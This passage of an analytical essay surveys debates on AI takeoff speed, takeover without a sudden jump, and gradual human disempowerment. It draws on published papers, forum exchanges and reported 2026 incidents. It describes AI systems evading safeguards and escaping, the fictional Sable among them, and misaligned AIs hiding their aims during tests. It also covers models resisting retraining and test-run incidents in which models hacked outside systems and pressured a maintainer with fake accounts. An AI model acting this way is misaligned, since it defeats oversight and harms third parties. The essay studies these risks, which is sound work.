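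Ord thinks there is probably a minimum time for each loop of AI improving AI. AI can redesign the software tools around a model in seconds, but those tools are a small part of the system and would soon run out of room for improvement. Designing a better way to train models takes months, and designing a successor to today's most advanced chipmaking machines takes decades. He considers it plausible that growth will start at its human pace, speed up as AI shortens the loop, settle into a much faster exponential, and finally level off. Even with no further acceleration, a tenfold speed-up would bring a decade of progress every year.

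### Software, chips and factories

How short the loop can get depends on what AI is improving. *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* (Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill, 2025) distinguishes explosions that need only better software from those that also need better chip technology, or robots to build and run chip factories.

| What AI must improve | Longest delay in the loop | Chance that progress accelerates | Who controls the explosion |
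|---|---|---|---|
| Software | About 3 months to train a leading model | 50% | Owners of existing chips and the best software, perhaps one company |
| Software and chip technology | Many months to make new chips | 75% | Also the firms that design and make chips |
| Software, chip technology and chip production | Years to build factories | 90% | Also mining, construction and energy firms |

The percentages are rough judgements, based on how much past research effort has achieved, and they ignore obstacles such as regulation or war.

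A software explosion could happen inside one firm, using chips already in its data centres. An explosion that also needs better chips involves companies in Taiwan, South Korea, Japan and the Netherlands as well as the United States, so the leading AI firm would depend on other companies that could slow it down. One that needs more factories has to raise economic output, because it requires building mines, power plants and chip factories on a large scale.

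Davidson and colleagues expect AI to automate software research before chip design, and chip design before factory work. The software loop, which one firm could run alone, may therefore start first, but it is the one they are least confident would accelerate. They think a takeoff lasting minutes to days, like the weekend one in Hanson's basement scenario, is now very unlikely, because computing power is limited and training a leading model takes about three months. Some improvements to an already trained model could take only a day, but these would eventually run out.

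An intelligence explosion that depended on factories would be slower but no less drastic in the end. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra writes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that most of what people call slow takeoff still involves AI improving AI at an accelerating rate. The difference is that the loop needs physical automation to get going, so people would see physical signs of it earlier. According to 80,000 Hours' *How AI-driven feedback loops could make things very crazy, very fast*, people who emphasize software tend to expect an intelligence explosion lasting 3 to 12 months, while those who emphasize chips and robots expect 5 to 20 years.

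An economic loop can also run within a single firm. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026) that an AI company can spend its revenue on chips and data, which improve its AI and bring in more revenue. This is already happening, and it could speed up AI progress without much effect on national output.

Cunningham and colleagues also describe a "narrow" acceleration, in which AI rapidly gets better at improving algorithms but not at most of the work that people pay for. Such an acceleration would be easy to miss in growth figures. It would also give the firm that has the AI less power over everyone else than one might expect from a software explosion, unless the AI was also superhuman at something dangerous. Coding is a likely candidate for that dangerous skill, because software can check the results automatically, as it can when AI improves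 algorithms.

### Diminishing returns and bottlenecks

In *Against the singularity hypothesis*, the philosopher David Thorstad doubts that any such loop could keep accelerating for long. He grants for the sake of argument that AI may approach human intelligence, but rejects the further claim that self-improving machines would quickly become orders of magnitude more intelligent than people. He considers that claim so unlikely in advance that only very strong evidence could make it credible.

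Chalmers supported his proportionality thesis by comparing Turing with an average person. Thorstad replies that this example comes from the start of computing, before anyone had used up the easy ideas. He also argues that Chalmers confuses intelligence with the ability to design machines, since many people more intelligent than Turing could not have designed a computer.

Thorstad's own examples come from fields where research got harder. Drug companies won approval for more than forty drugs per billion dollars of research in the 1950s, but less than one in the 2000s. In semiconductors, research productivity fell eighteenfold between 1971 and 2014, and Moore's law continued only because firms kept adding money and people.

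But the semiconductor example can also support the other side. 80,000 Hours gives similar figures: between 1971 and 2011, investment in semiconductors rose eighteenfold and the computing power of a chip rose a millionfold. That is about four doublings of effort for twenty doublings of computing power. A loop accelerates if each doubling of effort produces more than one doubling of results. For chips the ratio was nearly five, even though each step was harder than the last. Davidson and colleagues warn that it would be lower for AI researchers, because the effort behind chips included equipment as well as thought. The ratio should also fall as chips approach physical limits.

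Thorstad also argues that exponential growth in computing power has brought only linear gains in ability, for example in Elo ratings, the scores used to rank chess and Go players. Ord's discussion of scales weakens this argument. Elo is a logarithmic scale, so a linear rise in rating means exponential growth in the odds of beating a given opponent.

Thorstad's argument from bottlenecks is harder to answer. If nine-tenths of an algorithm's work becomes instantaneous and nobody can speed up the rest, the whole algorithm runs only ten times faster. Such a bottleneck would end an intelligence explosion early, but Ord says a tenfold speed-up in AI research would bring a decade of progress every year. Thorstad separates the singularity hypothesis from "weaker economic claims", which he calls highly contentious but worth serious consideration. Someone could accept all his arguments against the singularity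 and still expect the fast growth Hanson describes.

A shortage of computing power would be most serious for a firm trying to run a software explosion alone, because it would have only the chips it already had. AI researchers test ideas by training models, so a million extra AI researchers might have to queue for those chips, though they might also design better experiments or learn more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) express how easily research labour can replace computing power as the elasticity of substitution between the two. If it is above 1, a software explosion is possible when λ exceeds β. If it is below 1, an explosion requires each discovery to make later ones so much easier that a fixed number of human researchers could cause one without AI, which Whitfill and Wu find fairly implausible.

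They estimated the elasticity from how OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek changed their mix of staff and chips between 2014 and 2024, as computing became cheaper relative to wages. One version of their model gave 2.58, meaning that labour can easily replace computing power. Another version assumed that experiments have to grow along with the leading models, and gave about zero, meaning that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

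These estimates rest on 27 data points. Whitfill and Wu also had to assume that every firm always used a third as much computing power for research as for training. Cunningham and colleagues, including Whitfill and Wu, later cited an estimate that OpenAI used nine times as much computing power for experiments as for final training runs in 2024. Assuming the wrong ratio would not bias the results if the true ratio stayed constant, but nobody knows whether it did. For now, the data cannot show whether a fixed supply of chips would stop a software explosion.

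A software explosion could also stall because AI cannot do every part of the research. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, objects to models in which enough weak researchers can replace a strong one. Such models imply that enough first-year computing students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's original GPT models. Tadepalli's model instead separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from how much work it does per unit of computing power.

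For an explosion, the share of tasks AI can do and its efficiency at them must both improve fast enough, and neither can make up for the other. In this model, if AI can do half the tasks, even unlimited AI labour raises research output only about sixfold, because people still have to do the other half. If AI learns to do more tasks without becoming more efficient, the same chips are spread over more work.

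Tadepalli expresses each kind of progress as a return that has to exceed 1. The best estimate is 3.45 for the range of tasks but only 1.07 for efficiency, and both could be well below 1. A software explosion occurred in 49% of simulations, including 85% of those with the fastest efficiency progress and none of those with the slowest. The 49% is probably too high, because the model leaves out the computing power needed for experiments and training.

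### How far the loop has closed

Two AI agents recently attempted the kind of research that a closed loop would require. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave them the main questions of two unpublished papers submitted to a leading AI conference. Each agent had six days, $3,000 to run its model, additional credit to spend on experiments, and access to the web. The people who wrote the papers then graded the results as conference reviewers would, which Kirgis and colleagues call a "shadow evaluation".

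The agents did all the engineering without human help, but the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had proposed ideas much like the authors' own, then dismissed them after tests on small or artificial datasets. Both agents gave up their most ambitious aims within ten hours and finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent. They sent drafts to AI reviewers dozens of times and never got an acceptance. They responded to criticism by adding caveats, even though they needed to change the research.

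Two papers are a small sample, and the graders knew that AI had written them and may have preferred their own approach. But another run, with a different company's model and software, failed in nearly all the same ways. In *Import AI 467*, Clark calls the result "somewhat bearish" for anyone who expects AI to automate its own development soon. The same issue reports that an unreleased OpenAI model solved ten open problems in mathematics and computer science. People had already posed those problems, and solutions to them are easy to check. The agents in the shadow evaluation, by contrast, had to decide for themselves what would count as an answer and when to abandon an approach. Kirgis and colleagues plan to repeat the test with newer models.

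AI companies can already use agents that need human direction. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports Anthropic's estimate that its Claude models led 26% of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1% in February. Claude "led" when it could complete most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervised. It led or collaborated on more than 90% of the work, but did not operate fully autonomously in any area Anthropic measured.

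The share of work that AI leads does not measure how much faster the research goes. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026), Anthropic said in August that AI had significantly sped up its research, but that it did not believe the pace had doubled.

Cunningham and colleagues estimate that AI progress could accelerate without more chips or people only if each one-point rise on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one score, made AI research at least 15% more productive. Using reports of how much AI helps engineers, they put the actual gain at about 9% since the launch of coding agents. At that level AI speeds up research, but each improvement contributes too little to the next for the acceleration to sustain itself. A firm that wanted to leave its rivals far behind would need another advantage, such as more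 chips. However, the gain has been rising, and the researchers do not rule out that it will soon pass the threshold.

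## Takeover by AI without a sudden jump

If AI speeds up research but no firm can use it to leave the others behind, there is no foom. AI systems might still seize power, and Hanson had asked Chalmers to explain how that concern could arise if the economy merely grew fast. Participants in a dispute over *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* came close to answering him in autumn 2025. In the book, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that a superintelligence built with techniques like today's would kill everyone on Earth. Reviewers asked whether that conclusion still follows if AI improves gradually.

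### An AI that decides against foom

In the first version of *More Was Possible* (2025), her review for the magazine Asterisk, Clara Collier wrote that everything in Yudkowsky and Soares's book depended on an intelligence explosion, which she also called "foom." She said they gave the idea two sentences in the introduction and never defended it. AI had improved steadily for years as developers found better algorithms and added computing power, so she wanted to know why that pattern would break.

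Max Harms (2025), in *Contra Collier on IABIED* (the book's initials), replied that the argument does not need an intelligence explosion. Harms, who works at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Soares is president, laid out its steps. The argument says that machines can in principle surpass people at everything. Developers grow AI systems through training and do not understand the result. Training for general competence gives those systems goals that nobody chose. Almost any goal gives a capable system a reason to gain power and remove threats. None of these four steps depends on how fast AI improves. The next step is that people have only one chance to give a superintelligence the right values, and Harms correctly guessed that Collier thought speed mattered at this step.

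The second part of the book is a story about a fictional company, Galvanic, and its AI, Sable. Galvanic runs Sable for sixteen hours overnight, using a new method that lets it do far more thinking in parallel. Sable works out how to get around its safeguards and escape from its data centre, and within months it takes over the world. Vaniver (2025) pointed out in a forum discussion of *More Was Possible* that Sable considers foom on page 135 and decides against it for now, because it has not solved its own alignment problem. *Alignment* means getting an AI to pursue the goals its maker intends, and a more intelligent successor might not share Sable's goals, just as Sable does not share Galvanic's. Harms says Yudkowsky and Soares deliberately kept any intelligence explosion out of the story until Sable has full control, to show that their argument works without one.

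This answers Collier better than it answers Hanson. Harms and Collier both used "foom" to mean runaway self-improvement, while Barnett's definition depends on whether one AI, or a united group, becomes stronger than everyone else combined before anyone can stop it. Sable nearly meets Barnett's definition without improving itself much. So the story describes a takeover without an intelligence explosion, but not one in a world where every system has rivals of similar strength.

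Harms pointed to a passage in which Yudkowsky and Soares say they could have written about thousands of superhuman AIs around the world, all waiting until a change of strategy would succeed militarily. They say in their online supplement that it is hard to predict whether a single AI will dominate. Harms sees no reason why several AI systems could not take off at about the same time.

### What Collier withdrew and what she kept

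Clara Collier replied to Harms in a comment. She now agreed that "foom" was inaccurate, and said she had tried several terms in her drafts and picked the most extreme. But she still thought the book's case needed "a pretty radical discontinuity" between the first AI with general human-level ability and earlier systems. Her revised review refers to fast takeoff instead of an intelligence explosion.

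Her main evidence was Sable, which seemed to her to gain overnight both a desire to escape and an ability to do it that no earlier model had. Other reviewers had a similar impression. According to the forum post *What the discontinuity is, if not FOOM?*, Scott Alexander thought Yudkowsky and Soares really do imagine one AI becoming frightening too fast for anyone to notice. The computer scientist Boaz Barak thought they assumed a sharp threshold between superintelligence and everything short of it.

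A commenter told Collier that Sable has the same general abilities as earlier models, only to a greater degree. Collier replied that people should then have learned something from those models about containing it. Someone who thought she had misread the story then wrote a longer comment. Yudkowsky and Soares write that AI models had been thinking about how to avoid retraining since 2024. Sable is the first whose plan works, and any story of takeover must include such a system, however smoothly AI improves. The writer compared the technical advances behind Sable to those between one generation of OpenAI's models and the next, and judged the story somewhat more abrupt than the most likely course of events. Safeguards on earlier models had already failed many times in ways that surprised developers, so the writer saw little reason to expect them to hold this time. Collier called that a fair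 point but said that supervision had often worked too.

Buck Shlegeris (2025), who runs the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, had a narrower complaint about the same night in *I enjoyed most of IABIED*. He thought a real company would increase the amount of parallel thinking in stages, if only for practical reasons, but that this probably would not have saved anyone if the company was as incautious as he expects. The story can therefore end the same way without the overnight jump, but only if people make mistakes. Collier saw the same difference between the book and *AI 2027*, a scenario in which people have several years of warnings and fail to act on them.

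Harms objected to how Collier linked predictable progress with slow progress. *AI 2027* extends existing trends and arrives at an intelligence explosion that, in one version, ends with everyone dead.

Much of the disagreement was about certainty. Collier said she would have agreed with a book whose title claimed an unacceptably high chance of death. She objected to Yudkowsky and Soares's claim that no current plan could work, because she could not see how to establish that without a discontinuity. Shlegeris would also accept a weaker thesis, that survival is quite uncertain and developers are not on course to show that powerful AI is safe. This common ground matters more for Hanson's challenge than the disagreement does, because both critics reject the book's conclusion but still think concern about AI makes sense without foom.

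### Smooth growth past a threshold

Yudkowsky and Soares describe the central difficulty as a gap between "before", when an AI is too weak to kill everyone or to stop people from changing its goals, and "after", when it would succeed if it tried. Engineers can test their ideas only before the gap, but the ideas have to work after it on the first try. In the supplement, they compare a gradual takeoff to raising unfriendly dragons, whose slow growth matters little if they will roast their keepers once they mature. Defenders of the book have also compared trusting a gradual takeoff to a ruler feeling safe from a coup because his general gets only one new soldier a day.

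None of this requires a jump in ability, because a steady cause can have an abrupt effect. One commenter on the forum post gave the example of the space shuttle Challenger, whose rubber seals grew cold before launch and then failed to hold back hot gas. The temperature would not have jumped at the point where the seals stopped working.

Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, express a related idea as a difference between two quantities:

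*G*(*t*) = *C*<sub>AI</sub>(*t*) − *C*<sub>control</sub>(*t*)

The first quantity is the ability of AI systems to do things with serious consequences, and the second is the ability of people and institutions to understand, monitor and interrupt them. Both can rise smoothly while the gap *G* widens, if AI improves faster. Sienicki and Sienicki warn that nobody has a common unit for the two, so the equation can't be used to determine when control fails. There may still be a safe margin while the gap widens, and the gap may already be dangerous even if it stays constant.

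Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025), in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom*, deny that there is a sharp before and after. They founded Mechanize, the company where Assadi works, and wrote partly to answer people who say its work will destroy the world. Their example is Microsoft, which nobody could easily shut down but which could not take over the world. They expect AI systems to spend time in a similar position, able to resist control in some circumstances but not others, while people observe and correct problems. They say genetically enhanced humans would give similar warning, because they would need many generations of enhancement before they could defeat everyone else.

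Microsoft shows that the middle range exists, but it is reassuring partly because most of its employees would refuse to join a coup, and courts can fine or imprison any who joined. Developers would need some other reason to trust a company staffed by thousands of copies of one AI. The dragon comparison, by contrast, is alarming partly because it assumes that the dragons are hostile and that nothing their keepers learn will change this, which Barnett and colleagues dispute.

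### Does practice on weaker systems carry over?

Christiano has accused Yudkowsky of switching between the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try and the claim that they cannot learn anything about alignment from experiments and failures before then. Christiano accepts the first claim and rejects the second. The philosopher William MacAskill quoted this distinction in his review of the book, and it removes much of the confusion in the dispute.

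Harms accepts both of Christiano's judgements. He compares superintelligence to an asteroid that astronomers discover late. Engineers would already know a great deal about spacecraft, all of it useful, but they would have only one attempt to deflect the asteroid. Collier had attributed to Yudkowsky the view that present work on alignment is irrelevant, but Harms says Yudkowsky regards it as insufficient. Once Collier and Harms set aside the claim of irrelevance, they disagree about whether practice on weaker systems will teach people enough to succeed with the first systems able to win.

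Gradual progress may not give warning of a takeover, because an AI that could not succeed has little reason to try. Harms suggests that weaker systems might avoid even thinking about taking over because doing so does not help them achieve their goals. A patient, misaligned AI could then behave exactly like a trustworthy one in every test.

How much developers can learn from tests depends on how often a patient misaligned system slips. Suppose they think their system is equally likely to be aligned or misaligned, and it passes 300 tests. If a misaligned system never slips, the chance that theirs is misaligned stays at 50%. If it would slip in 1% of tests, it would pass all 300 only about 5% of the time, so passing lowers the chance of misalignment to just under 5%. If it would slip in 0.1% of tests, the chance falls only to about 43%. A more capable system would probably slip less often, so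 developers would need more tests to learn as much about it.

Practice can also fail to carry over when an AI is hiding nothing. Yudkowsky and Soares give the example of companies that trained their chatbots in 2022, in English, to refuse requests for drug recipes. In 2024 users could still get around the training by asking in Portuguese. Another of Collier's commenters imagined an honest AI with a humourless overseer. If the AI starts being sarcastic, its thoughts no longer mean what they appear to mean, but the overseer may not notice.

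MacAskill thinks the book skips the most important period. He considers large, sudden leaps in intelligence unlikely, though AI might go from automating AI research to superintelligence in months or years. In that time, developers could use huge amounts of AI labour on alignment and would learn much more about what the first superintelligent systems will be like. People would align an AI slightly below human level, use it to help align the next one, and continue from there, so they would never have to align a strong superintelligence by themselves.

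Dividing AI development into small steps does not by itself make it safer. If there are ten steps, each with a 5% chance that alignment fails to carry over, the chance of at least one failure is 40%. With a hundred steps and a 0.5% risk at each, it is 39%. Small steps help if people can notice a failure and repair it before the next step, and MacAskill's plan depends on that. A misaligned AI that helped align its successor could pass on its flaw or hide it, and then even very small steps would give little protection.

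Shlegeris similarly argues that the world will have changed by the time superintelligence arrives. Powerful AI may have been in use for years, and researchers will have seen many systems do harmful things that nobody intended. He says Yudkowsky and Soares have to assume that none of these changes would affect the outcome. He rejects this "tricky hypothesis" and says they barely discuss it. Lawfare's review of their book says they leave three questions open: what happens before the first superhuman AI, how hard alignment is, and whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity.

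A commenter replying to Shlegeris compared present alignment research to alchemy, and the plan to have AI help with it to going from alchemy to a successful first moon landing in about three years. After some thought, the commenter called this only "moderately crazy", but still a reason to halt development. Another commenter had never heard a realistic account of things going well without an agreement to delay building superintelligence for quite a while. That commenter thought AI might help bring about such an agreement, but would not want to rely on it. Shlegeris agreed that the world should be far more cautious, and objected only to describing the risk without mentioning the possibility of success.

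### What developers learned in 2026

Barnett and colleagues wrote in November 2025 that people rarely, if ever, catch AI systems plotting to kill everyone, although millions use them every day. In their view, developers made language models far more obedient between GPT-1 and GPT-5 by releasing each model, finding its problems and fixing them in the next version.

*An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (Anthropic, September 2026) describes four cases in which Anthropic's Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a setup mistake had connected them to the internet. The models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. In one case, a model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned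 but found no attempt to hide it.

A separate incident involved more deception. In July, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI systems, tested Claude Mythos 5 with internet access on and the model's usual cybersecurity safeguards off. The institute's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026) reports that the model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. No harm resulted. When the institute replayed the scenario many times, telling the model that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often, although it often described attacking as harmful when asked separately.

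Newer Claude models attacked less in the replays. This is the kind of progress MacAskill and Barnett describe, where a flaw appeared in a system too weak to do lasting damage, people studied it, and later systems did better. The flaw's early appearance also counts against the idea that dangerous behaviour stays hidden until an AI is strong enough to win.

But the newer models' outputs also mentioned being tested more often. If the models attacked less because they had better goals, practice on the older model carried over. But they may have attacked less because they recognised the test, and then they might behave differently when they think nobody is watching. In the example of the 300 tests, the first explanation corresponds to an AI that has become trustworthy, and the second to one that slips less often. The lower attack rate alone cannot show how much each explanation contributed.

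The replays also showed that the model's behaviour did not match its answers. Developers who had only asked it whether such an attack was wrong would have received a reassuring answer. Jack Lindsey, who works on interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model) at Anthropic, described a broader version of this problem in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026). Lindsey wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly", and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts.

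That remark is about a single model moving from one situation to another. Transferring lessons to a much more capable model in untested situations should be at least as difficult. So Lindsey's observation supports Harms's claim that present methods are insufficient, even without a discontinuity. It gives less support to the claim that everyone will die. A model that behaves well only in narrow contexts may also pursue bad aims only in narrow contexts, and a takeover would require it to pursue one aim through months of varied work.

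All of this evidence comes from models that could not have taken over, a limitation Yudkowsky and Soares said such evidence would always have. The evidence still makes it hard to argue that weaker systems teach us nothing. But it does not show that fixing a flaw in a test also fixes it in general, and MacAskill's chain of increasingly capable helpers depends on developers making such general fixes at every step.

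### Many systems with the same flaw

AI systems might take over without any one of them being stronger than the others. Christiano described one way this could happen in his 2019 essay *What Failure Looks Like*. Training may favour AI systems that seek influence, since influence helps with many tasks and a system that seeks it has a reason to perform well while people are in charge. Companies and governments then hand more and more work to such systems, until people depend on them too heavily to recover if many failed together. A war, a cyberattack or a natural disaster then causes some systems to stop cooperating, which gives others a reason to do the same.

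Growth can be gradual and spread over thousands of firms before what Christiano called a correlated automation failure. The failure itself is sudden, but only because each system does better by waiting until enough others will act.

The danger depends on how much the systems have in common. Suppose ten AI systems watch one another, and each has a 10% chance of a flaw that would lead it to join a takeover. If the flaws are independent, the chance that all ten systems are flawed is one in ten billion. If the flaw comes from a training method that all ten share, the chance is 10%. Adding more watchers greatly reduces the risk from independent flaws but doesn't reduce the risk from a shared one.

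Sienicki and Sienicki identify another source of correlation. If essential institutions rely on the same models or computing infrastructure, errors that would once have stayed local can happen everywhere at once. They add that a severe failure leads to a permanent loss of control only if it has serious effects, spreads, continues despite attempts to stop it, becomes a catastrophe for civilisation and then prevents recovery. They insist on separate evidence for each step. Even if each of the six transitions in their sequence had a 90% chance of following from the last, the whole sequence would have only a 53% chance of occurring.

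The incidents of 2026 provide some evidence that different companies' models share flaws. CNN's *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (August 2026) and The Indian Express's *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's AI* (September 2026) report that these models entered real companies' systems during tests, much as Claude did. The models did not act together, however, and similar tests may partly explain why they behaved alike. Shared recklessness is also less dangerous than a shared readiness to seize an opportunity, because reckless systems are likely to reveal themselves at different times.

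On the forum, one participant argued that if training works as badly as Yudkowsky and Soares expect, having many AIs will not help, because none will be aligned enough to protect people. Another answered that many AIs are less likely to scheme together than one is to scheme alone. Both are right about different cases. A single trustworthy AI among the ten strongest could raise the alarm or help people resist, so a world with many AIs is safer if developers make them in truly different ways. Competition may discourage this, since companies tend to copy whatever training method performs best.

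### When a modest lead becomes decisive

The leading AI project could also pull away from its rivals without any break in trend. If ability doubles every *T* months, a leader *L* months ahead of a rival on the same path is *L*/*T* doublings ahead, so it has 2<sup>*L*/*T*</sup> times the rival's ability.

| Doubling time | Advantage from a six-month lead | Lead needed for a tenfold advantage |
|---|---|---|
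| 15 years (industrial economy) | 2.3% | 50 years |
| 3.6 months (METR's recent trend) | 3.2-fold | 12 months |
| 1 month | 64-fold | 3.3 months |

To dominate, the leader must have more power than all its rivals combined. Suppose it has ten rivals, each six months behind. If ability doubles every 3.6 months, the leader has about 24% of the total ability. If it doubles every month, the leader has 86%. If ability translated directly into power and the rivals could not respond in time, the second case would meet Barnett's definition of foom, even though ability grows along a smooth exponential curve.

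Growth this fast might not require AI to improve its own software. Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, expect very rapid technological development even without that feedback loop, and even if developers soon stop adding computing power and efficiency gains slow. But they do not forecast a doubling time of a month, and a six-month lead matters far less when growth is slower.

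The calculation also assumes that the lead stays at six months. Hanson expects leaks and common standards to shorten leads, and a stolen copy of a model could end one overnight. But theft would not necessarily make people safer, because a short lead protects them from domination by one project while putting dangerous systems in more hands. Yudkowsky and Soares imagine a company that alerts its government, which cautiously decides not to have the AI build a smarter one. Foreign intelligence services then steal a copy, and more reckless operators run it.

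Whatever the growth rate, a six-month lead means that the leader is alone in having each new ability for six months. If the doubling time is 15 years, rivals have most of the same tools throughout that period and can prepare for the rest. If it is one month, the leader gains six more doublings before rivals reach its present level. Legislatures and armies may need much of the six months just to agree on a response.

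### From ability to power

A 64-fold lead in ability does not necessarily give a company a 64-fold lead in power. METR's trend, for example, measures the length of the tasks that AI can complete. A 3.2-fold lead on that scale might mean that one company's AI can finish work that takes a skilled person three days, while its rivals' can finish one day's work. That lead would be worth a great deal of money, but it would not show that the company could win a war.

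Collier argued to Harms that takeover is a "two-place function", meaning that it depends on both the AI and the world it faces, so no level of intelligence is enough for world domination in all circumstances. Harms had defined the "it" in the book's title as a misaligned superintelligence capable of taking over. Collier agreed that such a system could take over, but replied that this did not show that every misaligned superintelligence could.

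Collier's main example was biology. Engineered organisms play a large part in the book's story, and the biologists she asked were extremely sceptical that anyone could design them without many rounds of laboratory work. Faster thinking does not make cells grow faster, and the accuracy of a simulation is limited by the data behind it. Collier expects a wide range of ability in which AI systems exceed human experts but could not take over alone. The outcome in that range would depend on how people respond, and on how others with AI of their own respond.

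Sienicki and Sienicki list six conditions for an AI to cause a catastrophe by itself: capability, autonomy, access to the outside world, the means to keep operating, skill at strategy, and weak safeguards. A lead in ability supplies capability and perhaps skill at strategy. Jones's argument about weak links applies here in reverse. Breaking one link may be enough to cause a disaster, but ruling afterwards requires control over many links, including power plants, chip factories and the people who run them.

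A takeover by a weaker AI could kill more people than one by a stronger AI. Shlegeris points out that a system barely able to win might have to kill people to take their resources, even if it would rather not, whereas a vastly superior one might not need to. On this reasoning, gradual progress makes a takeover attempt easier to stop but could raise the number of deaths if one succeeds.

People can also create the missing conditions themselves. Sienicki and Sienicki note that fairly limited systems become hard to control once their operators connect them to important decisions on a large scale. Shlegeris thinks people might deliberately or accidentally hand control to AI systems much weaker than those in the book. A company may give an AI its passwords, its bank accounts and the authority to use them because its competitors have already done the same. The AI then has access that an escaped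 system would have to steal.

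## Losing influence through ordinary competition

A company might give an AI control of its bank accounts because its rivals have done so. If enough companies, ministries and households make similar choices, people could end up with little say over the world, even if no AI ever tries to seize power. Writers on AI call this *gradual disempowerment*. Of all the scenarios in which people lose control, it is the closest to the general growth that Hanson contrasted with foom.

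### What competition rewards

Christiano gave an early version of this argument in the first half of *What Failure Looks Like*. Unlike the second half, on correlated failure, it does not depend on AI systems seeking influence. It first distinguishes goals that are easy to measure over a short period from goals that are not. A campaign that wants Bob to vote for Alice can try many messages and measure which ones work. If it wants to help Bob work out whether he *should* vote for Alice, it has no quick way to measure success. Similarly, police can reduce reported crime without preventing any crime, and an adviser can increase a client's wealth on paper without increasing what the client controls.

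Machine learning can try a huge number of strategies, so Christiano expects it to help most with goals that are easy to measure. In his scenario, companies get better at making profits, eventually by manipulating customers and capturing regulators. Investors still nominally own shares in these companies, but when they try to use their profits to change something, their advisers manipulate them into thinking they have succeeded. For a while, people notice such problems and choose better measures. Later the systems become too complex for human reasoning, and people have to leave the corrections to machines trained in the same way. A country that slows this process falls behind economically and militarily.

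Christiano thinks people might never agree on when things went wrong. They really would be getting richer for a while, and the early stages would look much like corporate lobbying. Well-informed people could reasonably disagree about whether the AI systems' aims were worse than those of shareholders or corrupt officials.

He thinks faster progress makes all this worse, up to a point. A fast enough takeoff would probably prevent this scenario rather than be a more extreme version of it, because AI would have no time to spread through the economy before something drastic happened. The same problems would then arise inside one laboratory.

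### Why institutions serve people

In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) developed the idea into a general argument. A leading machine learning conference published a version of it as *Position: Humanity Faces Existential Risk from Gradual Disempowerment*. They give two reasons why economies, governments and cultures serve people as well as they do. First, people steer these systems deliberately, for example by voting and by choosing what to buy. Second, the systems depend on human work and thought, so they need people to be fed, educated and reasonably content. The influence people get from this dependence is easy to overlook because nobody has seen a society without it.

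Firms pay workers because they need them, and they make what workers want because workers spend their wages. If AI does the work more cheaply, workers lose those wages and, with them, their influence over what firms make. Firms can still trade with one another, but human customers matter less. A firm that keeps slower and more expensive people in charge loses business to firms that do not.

Governments need taxes, so they gain from having a productive population. They also need soldiers, police and officials, who can refuse orders. Kulveit and colleagues compare a government funded by AI to a *rentier state*, one that lives mainly on income such as oil revenue. Such a government has less reason to listen to its citizens because it does not need their taxes. Norway shows this is not inevitable, since it was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. But Norway's government still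 needs Norwegians to run its hospitals and serve in its army, whereas a government that had automated both would not need its citizens for either.

Harmful customs face a similar restraint. In the past, customs that left people too sick or poor to work tended to die out with the people who followed them. Once a society no longer depends on human work, such customs can spread without weakening it. AI systems may also produce most of what people read and watch, and some of it may exploit human weaknesses.

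Each kind of drift makes the others harder to correct. People who lose their wages need the government to redistribute income, but that government now depends less on them. The firms that hold most of the wealth can lobby the government and pay for the media that shape what voters want.

Kulveit and colleagues conclude that aligning each AI with its designers' intentions is not enough. In a fishing fleet, for example, every boat may do exactly what its captain wants, and the fish can still disappear because no captain can afford to stop first. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring how much influence people still have, limiting AI's role in important decisions, and giving people AI delegates that can represent them at machine speed. But they say that nobody has a concrete and plausible plan for stopping the process, which they think could end in human extinction.

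### Who owns the fast-growing capital

Suppose humans hold 99 units of wealth, which grows by 5% a year. AI-run companies that no human owns hold one unit, which doubles every year.

| Year | Human wealth | Wealth of AI-run companies | Human share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99 | 1 | 99% |
| 5 | 126 | 32 | 80% |
| 10 | 161 | 1,024 | 14% |
| 15 | 206 | 32,768 | 0.6% |

Both growth rates stay constant, and nobody takes anything from anyone. After ten years, humans are 63% richer, but their share of total wealth has fallen to 14%. Kulveit and colleagues call this *relative* disempowerment, as opposed to *absolute* disempowerment, in which people can no longer secure what they need to live. The first can lead to the second when people have to compete for something scarce. If the price of land rises in line with total wealth, humans in year 15 have twice as much money as at the start but can buy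 less than 1% as much land. People who already own land are safe as long as the law protects their title.

Now suppose that humans own 99% of both kinds of capital. Their share stays at 99% however fast the second kind grows, and after ten years they have 1,173 units instead of 161. So the outcome depends on who owns the fast-growing capital. Humans could lose most of their share without a sudden jump or explosive growth. If the AI-run companies grew by only 10% a year and humans did not own them, the human share would still fall to 14% after about 140 years.

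In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), Tom Davidson disputes this part of the argument. He accepts that people will stop earning wages, but sees no reason why AI systems would come to own capital. Competition does not require it, because a person can compete just as well by letting her AI make money for her without supervision. If AI systems own nothing, all income goes to the owners of capital, who are human. Even if AI systems earned wages, Davidson thinks those wages might fall to the cost of running the systems, since firms could quickly build more computers. Governments could also tax AI income at more than 50% and give the money to people.

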